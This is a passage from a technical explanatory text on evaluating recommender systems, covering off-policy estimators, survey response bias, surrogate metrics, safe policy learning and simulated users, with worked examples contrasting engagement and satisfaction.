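Neither defence helps if the answers themselves are misleading. If people rate sentimental endings highly in the moment but think little of them the next day, training on an accurate predictor of those ratings will lead the policy to recommend them, and video makers will soon supply more. To notice this, a company would need a measure that the policy is not trained on, such as asking a small random group the next morning whether they were glad they had watched. It would have to keep those answers out of the reward, however useful they looked, or find another check to replace them.

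## Estimating a new policy's value from old logs

A company can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how a new policy would score before showing it to anyone. The method uses the same importance weights as YouTube's 2019 training method. Engineers usually apply it to clicks, watch time or another measure of engagement. If the log also contains survey answers, they can repeat the calculation with satisfaction as the outcome. When estimated engagement rises and estimated satisfaction falls, the company has evidence of a value gap.

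### Scoring one log twice

Suppose a site shows two kinds of video. People watch clickbait for 6 minutes on average, and 30% of them are satisfied with it. They watch tutorials for 4 minutes, and 80% are satisfied. The logging policy β showed each kind half the time, and the new policy π would show clickbait 80% of the time. Each logged view of clickbait then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tutorial view has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

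| | Clickbait | Tutorials | Average in the log | Estimate for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | – |
| Minutes watched | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Share satisfied | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The estimate for minutes is 0.5 × 1.6 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 5.6, and the estimate for satisfaction is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.40. A team that ran only the first calculation would see a 12% improvement and miss that satisfaction would fall by more than a quarter. With only two kinds of video, these estimates could be calculated without weights. In a real log, the probabilities differ for every user and video, and the weights make the same correction row by row.

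The general formula is

V̂(π) = average over the log of [π(a|s)/β(a|s)] × r,

where r is whichever outcome the team wants to estimate. Statisticians call this the inverse-propensity estimator, because the propensity β(a|s) is in the denominator. It is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs, if three conditions hold. The logging policy must have had some chance of showing everything the new policy might show, which is the common-support condition. The recorded propensities must be correct. And nothing missing from the log may have influenced both what the old system showed and how people responded.

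The last condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the old system showed more clickbait late at night, when tired people watch anything for longer, and the log omits the hour. Part of the 6 minutes is then due to the hour rather than the videos, and a policy that shows clickbait at noon will get less watch time than estimated. The calculation also assumes that people's responses stay fixed, so it misses any change in taste caused by seeing more clickbait.

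### Two ways to steady the estimate

The weights average 1 in the long run, but a particular log can differ by chance. If 110 of 200 rows happen to be clickbait, the average weight is 1.06, and the inverse-propensity estimate of watch time is 6.0 minutes. Only a policy that showed nothing but clickbait could achieve that. The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of rows:

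V̂(π) = Σ w r / Σ w, with w = π(a|s)/β(a|s).

This brings the estimate down to 5.7 minutes, close to the true 5.6. But the division can also make an estimate worse. For satisfaction in the same log, it changes the estimate from 0.41 to 0.38, when the true value is 0.40. The self-normalised estimate is also slightly biased in small samples, though the bias disappears as the log grows.

A doubly robust estimator adds a model m(s, a) that predicts the outcome for each item. It scores the new policy with the model's predictions, then uses the log to correct the model's errors:

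V̂(π) = average over the log of [ Σ_b π(b|s) m(s, b) + w × (r − m(s, a)) ].

Suppose the model predicts that 50% of viewers will be satisfied with clickbait and 70% with tutorials. These predictions alone give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, which would make the new policy look almost harmless. The correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7) = −0.14, so the estimate is 0.40 again. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is right. It is useful for satisfaction because a survey model can score every row, while the few real answers correct it.

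Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, warn that the doubly robust method doesn't always reduce noise and that the plain estimator sometimes does better. They extend baselines from training to evaluation by subtracting a constant from every reward and adding it back at the end. In their simulations, this gave smaller errors than the self-normalised and doubly robust estimators, and it didn't require training a second model.

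### Estimating the difference directly

A launch decision depends on how the new policy compares with the one in use. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, therefore estimate the difference in one step. If π is the new policy, πₚ the production policy and β the policy that collected the data, then

Δ̂ = average over the log of [(π(a|s) − πₚ(a|s))/β(a|s)] × r.

The production and logging policies are often separate, because a company may collect data with a more random version of its system on a small share of traffic. Where π and πₚ would choose an item equally often, the weight is zero, so the noise in those rows drops out. The conditions for the estimate to be unbiased are the same as before. It is less noisy than an estimate of the new policy's value alone if

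Var(V̂(πₚ)) < 2 × Cov(V̂(π), V̂(πₚ)),

which tends to hold when the two policies behave alike.

In the example, the production policy is also the logging policy, so the weights are +0.6 for clickbait and −0.6 for tutorials, and the estimated change in satisfaction is −0.15. With 200 survey answers split evenly between the two kinds of video, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06. Estimating the two policies separately and treating their errors as unrelated would give a margin of 0.10. Subtracting the average satisfaction of 0.55 from every answer before weighting it would shrink the 0.06 margin to about 0.04.

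The gain can determine whether a real difference is detectable. In one of Jeunen and Ustimenko's simulations, the true difference was 0.005. Separate estimates never detected it in a thousand repetitions, but paired estimates often did when there was enough data. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to live experiments, where overlap between two policies can make the comparison more precise.

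### What 200 answers are worth

The figure of 200 is realistic. If the site surveys 10,000 views and 2% of people answer, it has 200 answers and 10,000 watch times. Weighting reduces both, because a few rows then count for more than the others. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

For 100 answers with weight 1.6 and 100 with weight 0.4, the effective sample size is 200²/272, or about 147. This loss is modest, but it grows quickly as the new policy moves away from the old one. If the logging policy had shown clickbait only 5% of the time, about ten of the 200 answers would be for clickbait, each with a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would be about 16.

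Jeunen and colleagues found that the usual confidence intervals are also too narrow when the effective sample is small. In their simulations, 95% intervals often missed the true value until the log had around 10,000 rows, so a team that used the usual formula on 200 answers could be overconfident in a wrong estimate. They widened the intervals according to the effective sample size, and the best version reached 95% coverage with about a sixtieth of the data, on average.

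The site can estimate watch time from about 7,400 effective rows, but satisfaction from only 147. A gain of a few seconds per view may be easy to detect, while a fall of 0.03 in satisfaction is too small to distinguish from noise. If managers stop a launch only when they see statistically significant evidence of harm, they will approve many policies that make people less satisfied. They could instead require evidence that satisfaction has not fallen by more than a set amount, so that too little data would block a launch.

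*A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) offers another way to train a policy when answers are scarce. It assumes that the log records the outcome of interest only sometimes, and it uses clicks and time spent, which are nearly always available, to reduce the noise. A setting controls how much these secondary signals count as goals in their own right. Any positive value makes engagement part of the objective, so a team that wanted an independent check on satisfaction would leave the setting at zero.

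Capping large weights also reduces noise, as it did in YouTube's training, but it distorts an evaluation in a predictable direction. If the team caps the weights in the example at 1, the plain estimates fall to 3.8 minutes and 0.31, so a policy that raises engagement appears to lower it. The self-normalised estimates are 5.4 minutes and 0.44. Both are closer than the true values to the old policy's 5.0 and 0.55, so the cap hides part of the rise in engagement and part of the fall in satisfaction.

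### Videos the old policy never showed

More answers don't help estimate satisfaction with a video that nobody saw. Suppose the new policy would show clickbait 50% of the time, tutorials 30%, and live repair classes, which the site has never recommended, 20%. The weights for the first two are 1.0 and 0.6. The plain estimate of satisfaction is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39, which assumes the classes satisfy nobody. The self-normalised estimate is 0.39/0.8, or 0.49, which assumes the classes are as satisfying as the new policy's other recommendations, on average. The true figure could be from 0.39 to 0.59, and the old policy scored 0.55, so we can't tell from the log whether satisfaction would rise or fall.

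The average weight here is 0.8 instead of 1, which is a warning sign. A company should check this average for every policy it evaluates, because a training algorithm may exploit the same weakness. Jeunen and colleagues point out that the algorithm can raise its self-normalised score by moving probability onto choices outside the log. This shrinks the total weight in the denominator, so the estimate rises without any evidence that users would respond well.

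The problem is worst when the old system was deterministic, always showing its top choices in the same order, because the log then contains only one page for each user. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that the main difficulty in this case is bias rather than variance. Its method bases the weights on clicked items instead of whole rankings. Two different pages can lead to a click on the same video, so the new policy may have some overlap with the log even if it would never produce the same page. The method still can't estimate the value of a video that the old system never showed.

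### Whole sessions and whole pages

The weights above each apply to a single recommendation. A survey answer about a whole session depends on every recommendation the person saw, so its weight is the product of all their weights. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recorded choices, the session's weight is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Even for the mild policy change in the example, the estimate becomes too noisy over a session. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4 at each of 20 steps, the effective sample size is about 1/470 of the actual one, so 10,000 session surveys would provide about as much information as 21. Keeping only the weight for one recommendation, as YouTube's training method did, would reduce the noise, but the estimate would miss a fall in satisfaction that appears only after the tenth clickbait video in a row.

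Pages raise a similar difficulty, because ten videos can appear in more than 3.6 million different orders, so few logged pages will match what a new policy would show. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) reports that most methods for learning from such logs fail because of the resulting noise. Its method uses one policy to choose the first few items, then another to arrange the rest. The reward model only has to predict the differences between pages that share the same top items, which is easier than predicting the value of every page. The method relies on that model for the lower positions, so errors in predicting how the end of a page affects satisfaction could lead to worse rankings.

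### The people who answer

Survey answers come only from people who choose to respond. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that people who give higher ratings are also more likely to respond, based on data from a large Google recommender.

With the response rates from the earlier survey example, 3% for satisfied viewers and 1% for dissatisfied ones, the self-normalised estimates are 0.79 for the old policy and 0.67 for the new one, while the true values are 0.55 and 0.40. Both estimates are far too high, but they still correctly rank the old policy above the new one. A bias that differs between videos can reverse this ranking, though only if the response rates are very lopsided. Suppose 3% of viewers who enjoyed a clickbait video answer the survey but only 0.25% of those who regretted watching it do, while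 2% of tutorial viewers answer whether or not they were satisfied. Satisfaction would then appear to rise from 0.81 under the old policy to 0.83 under the new one.

The Google team trained a second part of its satisfaction model to predict whether each person would answer a survey, and divided each answer's weight by that probability. They limited these weights to the middle half of their range to reduce noise, accepting some bias. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among the people least likely to answer surveys and rose slightly among those most likely to answer.

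That result suggests the correction helped the people whom surveys represent worst. But like Meta's weighting by age and activity, it can't adjust for people who don't answer a survey because of how they felt about a video, so it wouldn't remove the reversal in the clickbait example.

Randomised experiments can have this problem too. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) shows how optional surveys can bias the comparison in an A/B test, because the two groups may respond at different rates. If a new policy makes unhappy people less willing to answer, average reported satisfaction rises even if nobody is happier.

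### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Off-policy evaluation can estimate only outcomes that the log contains. Some outcomes that companies care about take months to appear, so companies predict them from early signals. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, call a single early measurement a proxy metric. A surrogate index predicts the long-run outcome from one or more proxies and facts about the user. Their typical problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

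Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that return visits are also hard to learn from directly because they are rare. Jeunen and colleagues had this problem when they tried to evaluate new ranking weights offline. They had randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, but the interval for the number of retained users was so wide that it included a 300% increase, which no change in ranking could cause. They switched to a learned reward, a combination of signals fitted to past experiments to detect improvements in the company's main goals as reliably as possible.

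With this reward, the offline estimate was precise enough to justify live tests. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from three two-week tests. One used a policy that Jeunen and Ustimenko trained with the paired estimator.

| Policy tested | Users | Learned reward | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimator, first platform | 6.4 million | +0.04% to +0.27% | −0.05% to +0.07% |
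| Paired estimator | 14.8 million | +0.14% to +0.32% | −0.04% to +0.06% |
| Ordinary estimator, second platform | 10 million | +0.03% to +0.51% | +0.01% to +0.25% |

The offline gains in the learned reward carried over to real users in all three tests, which is good evidence for the estimators. Retention rose detectably in only one. The intervals for the other two include a small improvement, so they don't show that the learned reward is a bad proxy, but there is no sign in those tests that raising it brought people back.

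A surrogate index built from ordinary logs depends on strong assumptions. The change must affect the late outcome only through the early signals, nothing else may influence both, and the relationship between them must stay the same under the new policy. The second assumption fails because people with more free time both watch more this week and return more next month. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, where several standard non-experimental methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign.

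Learning the relationship from past experiments is safer, but chance differences between test groups can still distort it. Suppose a company runs many tests of changes that do nothing. By chance, one group in each test will contain slightly keener users, who click more in the first week and also return more in the second month. Across the tests, clicks will appear to predict retention even though no change affected either. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Learning the relationship is useful in practice because, as Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) at Netflix explain, an experiment can show clearly that a change raised the click-through rate and still be too small to show whether it affected retention.

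Early signals usually predict retention fairly well. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarises a test of a surrogate index on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 versions of the product. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the outcome after 63 days in 95% of cases, and 79% of the launches these predictions supported were also right by the later measure. The second figure is lower, probably because most changes make no clear difference, so the two measures usually agree on not launching.

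The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, also thought that effects seldom change sign over time. They named changes to content quality as one exception. For example, when Facebook tested feeds with fewer quality rules, activity rose at first, but the rise later reversed. Impressions were about 0.4% higher after a month, and removing the rules against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. When Facebook decided to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but rose above the comparison group's within a year. At Bing, deliberately worse search results made people work harder on their queries before they gradually came back less often.

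A low average error rate therefore gives little reassurance about clickbait, because the exceptions are concentrated in the kind of change where engagement and value are most likely to diverge. Companies can also create exceptions by optimising a proxy. One participant described finding that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sending a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 engagement, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before.

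Even a perfect surrogate for retention would predict only whether people come back, which is a form of engagement. Learning a surrogate for wellbeing would require many long experiments that measured wellbeing, and most platforms have run too few long experiments to learn a good surrogate for daily use.

### Offline gains that disappeared at Netflix

In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) describe large gains from deep learning when Netflix tested models offline on old data. In one comparison, giving a model the exact time of each viewing instead of a rough category improved its ranking score by more than 30 percentage points. But large offline gains sometimes vanished in A/B tests with members and, in rare cases, turned into losses.

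They give two main reasons. First, models train on data that the old recommender shaped, then serve people in different conditions. Second, models train on short-term proxies such as plays, whose connection to long-term satisfaction may hold for a simple model but fail for a more powerful one. If the proxy is the wrong target, a better model optimizes for that target more accurately. The ten-item example, in which a perfect correction leads the system to recommend only a worthless video, is an extreme case of this problem.

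Much of this offline testing measured how well a model predicted held-out behaviour. Off-policy evaluation is instead designed to estimate what would happen if the model chose the recommendations, and Steck and colleagues list it among the improvements they made to their metrics. It addresses the first reason, within the limits above, but it can't address the second, because the weights multiply whatever reward the team supplies.

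Three years later, *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reported that better offline scores still often led to flat or negative results online, usually when the proxy reward was out of line with long-term satisfaction. The paper's solution is to adjust the reward until the improved model also does better in a live test. This is sensible, but it defines satisfaction as whatever the live test measures. Steck and colleagues say that Netflix measures the value of its recommender by member retention, so the process aligns a short-term proxy with whether members stay subscribed.

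### What a safety guarantee covers

Some recent methods are meant to guarantee that a new policy is "safe", which in this literature means only that, with high probability, it performs no worse than the old one on the chosen reward.

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, state the requirement as

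Pr( V(π) > C ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here C is a threshold, usually the logging policy's value, and δ is the permitted chance of error. The method, Safe OPG, trains the policy on one part of the log and uses the other to calculate a lower bound on the policy's value from capped importance weights. The bound is the estimated value minus an allowance for noise and another for the largest reward any single row could contribute. If the bound is below C, training pulls the policy back towards the logged choices that earned a reward.

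In the clickbait example, suppose that watch times for each kind of video have a standard deviation of 4 minutes and never exceed 30. With 10,000 rows and δ = 5%, the lower bound on the clickbait policy's watch time is about 5.4 minutes. This is above the old policy's 5.0, so the clickbait policy counts as safe by this method, even though it would lower satisfaction from 0.55 to 0.40.

A policy that shows tutorials 80% of the time would raise satisfaction to 0.70. With 200 survey answers, the lower bound on its satisfaction is 0.49, so the method can't certify that it is as good as the old policy. That would take about 350 answers. The mathematics is correct in both cases. The guarantee is easy to obtain for engagement because the data are plentiful, but it doesn't cover any outcome that the company leaves out.

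Kiyohara and colleagues tested Safe OPG in a simulation built from a million film ratings, with 800 films that the old policy could recommend and 200 new ones. They counted only the top rating as a success and set C at 95% of the old policy's value. Safe OPG nearly always met this requirement, while ordinary methods sometimes produced policies far worse than the old one. But Safe OPG hardly ever recommended the new films, since the log contained no evidence about them. The researchers therefore propose releasing a series of policies, using each one's margin above the threshold to allow more exploration in the next. With a threshold below 100%, losses can accumulate over many releases. If each new policy could be 5% worse than the last and the company reset the benchmark every time, ten releases could lose 40% of the original value.

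Evaluating rankings requires further assumptions, since a low-placed item may get few clicks only because few people noticed it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* first derives a safety guarantee for a model in which the chance of noticing an item depends only on its position. In simulations on three public search datasets, the safe method matched the production ranking after about 400 interactions, avoiding the long initial period in which the ordinary method performed worse than that ranking. The guarantee fails if people don't behave as the model assumes, for instance if a lurid thumbnail draws attention to an item at the bottom of the page.

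A second method in the same work, proximal ranking policy optimization, does not need the assumption about user behaviour. It limits how much a policy can gain in training by moving away from the production ranking, which limits the damage a misleading log can do. It reached the production ranking's level within a few hundred queries, even when simulated users clicked adversarially. This guarantee is stronger, but it defines safety relative to the existing ranking. If the production policy already keeps people watching things they regret, a new policy that does the same counts as safe.

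The mathematics behind these guarantees also works for measures other than clicks. A company could train a policy to raise engagement, then apply the lower bound to satisfaction and reject any policy it could not show to be at least as satisfying as the old one. It would need far more survey answers than most platforms collect, and a way to account for people who don't respond. It would also reject some good policies for lack of evidence.

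## Forecasting effects on users with learned and simulated users

Estimates from reweighted logs miss any change in taste that the new policy would cause. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast such changes before release. A company would train a model of its users on old logs, let the unreleased policy recommend items to that model, and compare the resulting tastes with tastes the company has some reason to trust.

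### Inferring tastes from choices

The method describes a user's current tastes with a list of numbers, u, and an item with another list, x. The dot product x·u is the engagement value the user gets from the item. In the experiment, both lists represented directions on a circle, so the value was 1 if the item matched the user's taste exactly, 0 if the two were at right angles, and −1 if they pointed in opposite directions.

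At each step, the recommender shows a slate and the user picks one item. The log records the slates and the picks, but not u. To get from picks to tastes, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice rule called the conditional logit:

P(x | slate, u) = exp(β x·u) / Σ exp(β x′·u),

where the sum runs over the items x′ in the slate. The number β controls how consistently people pick what they like best. With β = 0, they pick at random.

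A neural network reads a user's slates and picks so far and outputs probabilities for her tastes at the next step. The choice rule turns these into probabilities for her next pick:

P(pick | history, slate) = Σ_u P(pick | slate, u) × P(u | history).

Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Because the data doesn't include users' actual tastes, the network learns to output tastes that would explain those choices, including how those tastes change after particular slates.

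To forecast the effect of an unreleased policy, the company starts from a user's real history. The policy chooses a slate, the model simulates the user's pick, both go into the history, and the cycle repeats. The forecast is the average over many runs. If people in the log chose more crash compilations after seeing several of them, a policy that shows many compilations will shift the simulated users' tastes towards crashes.

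### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

A forecast that tastes will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes. They list a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and flag anything that departs far from them. They use two:

- the user's initial preferences, which amounts to no change at all;
- "natural" shifts, meaning the preferences she would have formed if the site had recommended items at random.

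The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ],

where xₜ is the item she picks at step t under the policy, uₜ is her taste at that point, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the taste she would have had under the safe shift. Suppose the woman with the broken brake starts with a taste for repair videos, and crash compilations lie at right angles to it. If a policy has moved her taste all the way to crashes, each compilation is worth 1 by her new taste and 0 by her original one, so each adds 1 to the distance.

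Training then maximises engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from her initial tastes and ν₂ times the distance from her natural ones. Collecting the terms gives, for each step,

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u + ν₁ x·uⁱⁿⁱᵗⁱᵃˡ + ν₂ x·uⁿᵃᵗᵘʳᵃˡ.

With both weights at one third, this is the average of three scores for the same item, which the experiment weighted equally. If random recommendations would not have changed the woman's taste, the scores for a compilation shown after the shift total 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The scores for a repair video shown to her without the shift total 3.

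The penalty requires an estimate of what each user liked at the start, but existing users have already spent years with earlier recommenders. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to infer a user's initial tastes from later behaviour, and a third to predict how those tastes would have developed under a different policy.

### What the policies did to simulated users

The researchers couldn't observe real users' true preferences, so they tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. Following an idea from economics, these users gradually adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. They expect future slates of recommendations to resemble the most common items in the latest one.

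All the simulated users start with tastes near 130° on the circle. The researchers made users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 270°, with a smaller peak in consistency at 80°. Consistent users pick better matches and so produce more engagement, which means a long-horizon policy can increase engagement by moving users to 270°. Under random recommendations, users drift towards 80° instead.

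In the first test, the policies trained on the true simulated users, without the learned model, and the researchers scored them with the users' true tastes. Each score is a run's total, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Engagement | Same items, by initial tastes | Same items, by natural tastes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
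| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon policy raised engagement by 31% but lowered the combined score by 35%. It moved users' tastes to near 270°, and an item that suits a taste of 270° is worth −0.77 to someone whose taste is still at 130°. The short-horizon policy also shifted tastes in that direction, but less, even though it had no incentive to do so.

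The penalised long-horizon policy has by far the best combined score, but it was trained on that same combination, so the score mainly shows that the training works. The policy's loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but it is 30% compared with the unpenalised policy, and it leaves engagement below that of the short-horizon policy, so a company would lose all the engagement it had gained by planning ahead. The loss on a real platform could be much smaller, since the researchers chose a setting in which shifting users' preferences greatly increases engagement.

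The distance measure can also be negative. Under the penalised long-horizon policy, the items people picked were worth 6.21 by their initial tastes and only 5.28 by their current ones. The objective rewards this too, so a policy can gain by recommending items that fit users' initial tastes better than their current ones.

### Where the learned model went wrong

A company would have only the learned model, so the second test used it to score the policies and, in some cases, also to train them. The model had learned from 7,500 of 10,000 recorded trajectories, each ten steps long. The researchers kept the other 2,500 to check its predictions.

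| Long-horizon policy | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly ranked the penalised policy first in both pairs. Training on the learned model also worked nearly as well as training on the true users, with a true score of 15.52 compared with 16.05, although the model was never given any user's tastes.

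But the model understated the problem, estimating a difference of 6.0 between the first pair of policies when the true difference was 9.7. The largest error was for the unpenalised policy trained on the learned model, where the estimate was more than double the true score. This may be partly because a policy trained on a model can exploit the model's errors, as happens with satisfaction predictors.

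For that policy, the model estimated engagement at 6.49, very close to the true figure of 6.40. Nearly all of the error came from the comparison with natural tastes, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A company that checked the forecast in a live test would find that the engagement estimate was accurate and might trust the rest of the forecast. But the comparison with natural tastes, which was badly wrong, depends on tastes that people would have had under recommendations they never got, and no log records those.

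The ranking test was also easy because the policies in each pair were far apart. The unpenalised long-horizon policy is actually 3.4 points worse than the short-horizon one. If the model had scored the short-horizon policy perfectly, its estimate of 8.91 for the long-horizon policy would have reduced that difference to 0.8, and a slightly larger error would have reversed the order.

### How much rests on the choice rule

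Suppose a slate contains a repair video and a crash compilation, and the woman picks the compilation 73% of the time. With β = 1, the choice rule implies that the compilation is worth 1.0 more to her than the repair video. With β = 4, it implies a difference of only 0.25. The strength of preference inferred from the same picks therefore depends on the β that the designers choose.

Carroll and colleagues tested a choice rule with the wrong values of β. Estimates of people's tastes remained close to the best possible with a moderate error and got worse with a larger one. The model's predictions of people's picks also got worse. A company can observe those picks, so it could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison doesn't help when two rules predict the same picks. The researchers acknowledge that different tastes can produce identical choices, and they rely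 on the form of the network's output to favour sensible tastes.

The rule also treats every pick as an expression of taste. If the woman picks compilations on impulse and regrets it, the network will infer that she likes them and forecast what tempts her instead of what she values. A policy that made her more impulsive without changing what she values would appear to change her preferences, while one that had always exploited her impulses would not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" are a hidden cause of behaviour in the moment, poorly suited to capturing what people want over the long term.

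The simulated users must also pick something from every slate. The researchers suggest adding an option to pick nothing. A real application would need this option, because closing the app is one of the clearest signals a user can give.

### Whether old logs cover the new policy

The logs in the experiment were unusually helpful. In half of the trajectories, each slate concentrated on one randomly chosen type of content. In the other half, 80% of the slates were an even mix of all types. Neither kind of slate depended on what the user liked.

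Real logs are very different, because a site shows crash compilations mostly to people who already seem interested in them. If those people choose more compilations later, a model may attribute the change to the videos even though their interest was growing anyway. Carroll and colleagues hope that large platforms have used enough different policies to provide the necessary variety. That is plausible for single recommendations, but a long-horizon policy may keep showing one kind of content for weeks in a pattern that no earlier policy produced. Even the experiment's helpful logs would seldom have contained long runs of slates concentrated on one type of content, which may be another reason the model misjudged the unpenalised policies.

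Outsiders have less data than the company for forecasting how a recommender will affect users. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) set out to test whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder for customers to change their preferences, but only a biased fraction of the recommender's input data is public.

### Are random recommendations natural?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a policy with how a person's preferences would develop if she knew everything in the catalogue and had full control over those preferences. They use random recommendations as a stand-in. These remove the recommender's influence over what people see, but not the catalogue's. In the experiment, they spread content evenly around the circle, whereas a random sample of a real video site contains whatever people upload most, and people upload what the existing recommender rewards.

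A feed of random videos would also serve users poorly. YouTube's team refused to show people random videos even occasionally, so a company would have little data on how tastes develop under such a feed and would have to rely on the model to extrapolate. A user shown only random videos would probably leave, and her tastes a month later would depend on what she did instead. A feed of posts from accounts she already follows, like the chronological timeline in the Twitter audit, might be a more realistic comparison, although earlier recommendations influence whom people follow.

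The method can also penalise harmless changes. If a recommender introduces the woman to touring films and she comes to love them, it has moved her away from both safe shifts, so the method penalises it. The researchers accept this because they would rather penalise some harmless policies than miss harmful ones. But the method still misses a harmful change if random recommendations would have caused it too.

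### Simulators that researchers write by hand

Researchers can also write the rules for how preferences change themselves instead of learning them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes both approaches and notes that hand-written rules often come from psychology or from studies of how people change each other's opinions. The best-known tool for building such simulations is RecSim. Google released it in 2019, and the SlateQ experiments used it to simulate readers.

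RecSim separates a simulated user into parts: what she likes, how she chooses from a slate, and how her state changes after she consumes an item. A researcher can hide any part from the recommender. A researcher can also train a policy on users who follow one choice rule and test it on users who follow another, to see how much a result depends on the rule.

One of RecSim's environments is about the value gap. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) calls its two kinds of content chocolate and kale. Chocolate gets more engagement immediately, and kale gets less but slowly raises a hidden satisfaction level, which increases engagement later. At each step,

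p becomes βp + 1 after kale, and βp − 1 after chocolate,

where p is the user's accumulated experience of the site and β, unrelated to the β in the choice rule, controls how fast old experience fades. With β = 0.9, p approaches 10 on a diet of kale and −10 on a diet of chocolate.

The policy that maximises long-run engagement recommends kale while satisfaction is low and switches to chocolate once satisfaction passes a certain level. It doesn't maximise satisfaction, because in this model satisfaction counts towards the objective only through its effect on future engagement. The two-selves model gave a similar result, in which the platform keeps users just satisfied enough to return.

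Nobody validated these simulated users against real ones, and Google didn't intend them to be realistic. Hsu and colleagues (2019) write in *RECSIM* that they don't expect anyone to deploy policies learned in the simulator. In *RecSim*, Google's announcement of the tool, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) left fitting the simulated users to real logs for future work. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), which gives each simulated user a satisfaction rating separate from her choices, cautions against assuming that such studies need very realistic users. A simple simulation can show that an algorithm can exploit people, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's did, but it can't predict how much a particular policy will affect a platform's actual users.

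### YouTube Music's simulated newcomers

The most careful comparison with real behaviour comes from a much narrower task. YouTube Music asks new users to scroll through a list of artists and select the ones they like. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated these new users to test ways of choosing which artists to show.

One neural network generated each simulated new user's tastes. It was trained on data from existing users, using the artists they listened to most in their first weeks as evidence of what they already liked when they joined. A second network determined, for each artist, whether the simulated user selected it and whether they stopped. The simulated users then went through the production system, with safeguards to keep their choices from affecting anyone else.

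Hsu and colleagues trained these networks on data from an old policy and used them to predict the effect of a new one, which prioritized artists the user seemed likely to select. The table shows the change from the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05% to +3.04%) | −1.25% (−3.57% to +1.07%) |
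| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11% to +2.83%) | −1.02% (−1.74% to −0.31%) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03% to +2.36%) | −0.78% (−1.15% to −0.41%) |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did. The result for artists shown is fairly strong evidence, because both intervals exclude zero. All three intervals for selections include zero, so the close match between 1.36% and 1.17% could be partly luck.

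Hsu and colleagues point out that simulating more users reduces random noise but doesn't correct errors in the networks themselves. The simulation's narrow intervals could therefore surround a wrong estimate.

A later test compared three settings of another policy. The simulation ranked them correctly by selections, though the differences were small compared with the noise. It was less accurate on the number of artists shown, predicting rises of 0.47% to 0.75% for all three settings. In a large live test, the number fell by 0.29% under two settings and rose by 0.30% under the third.

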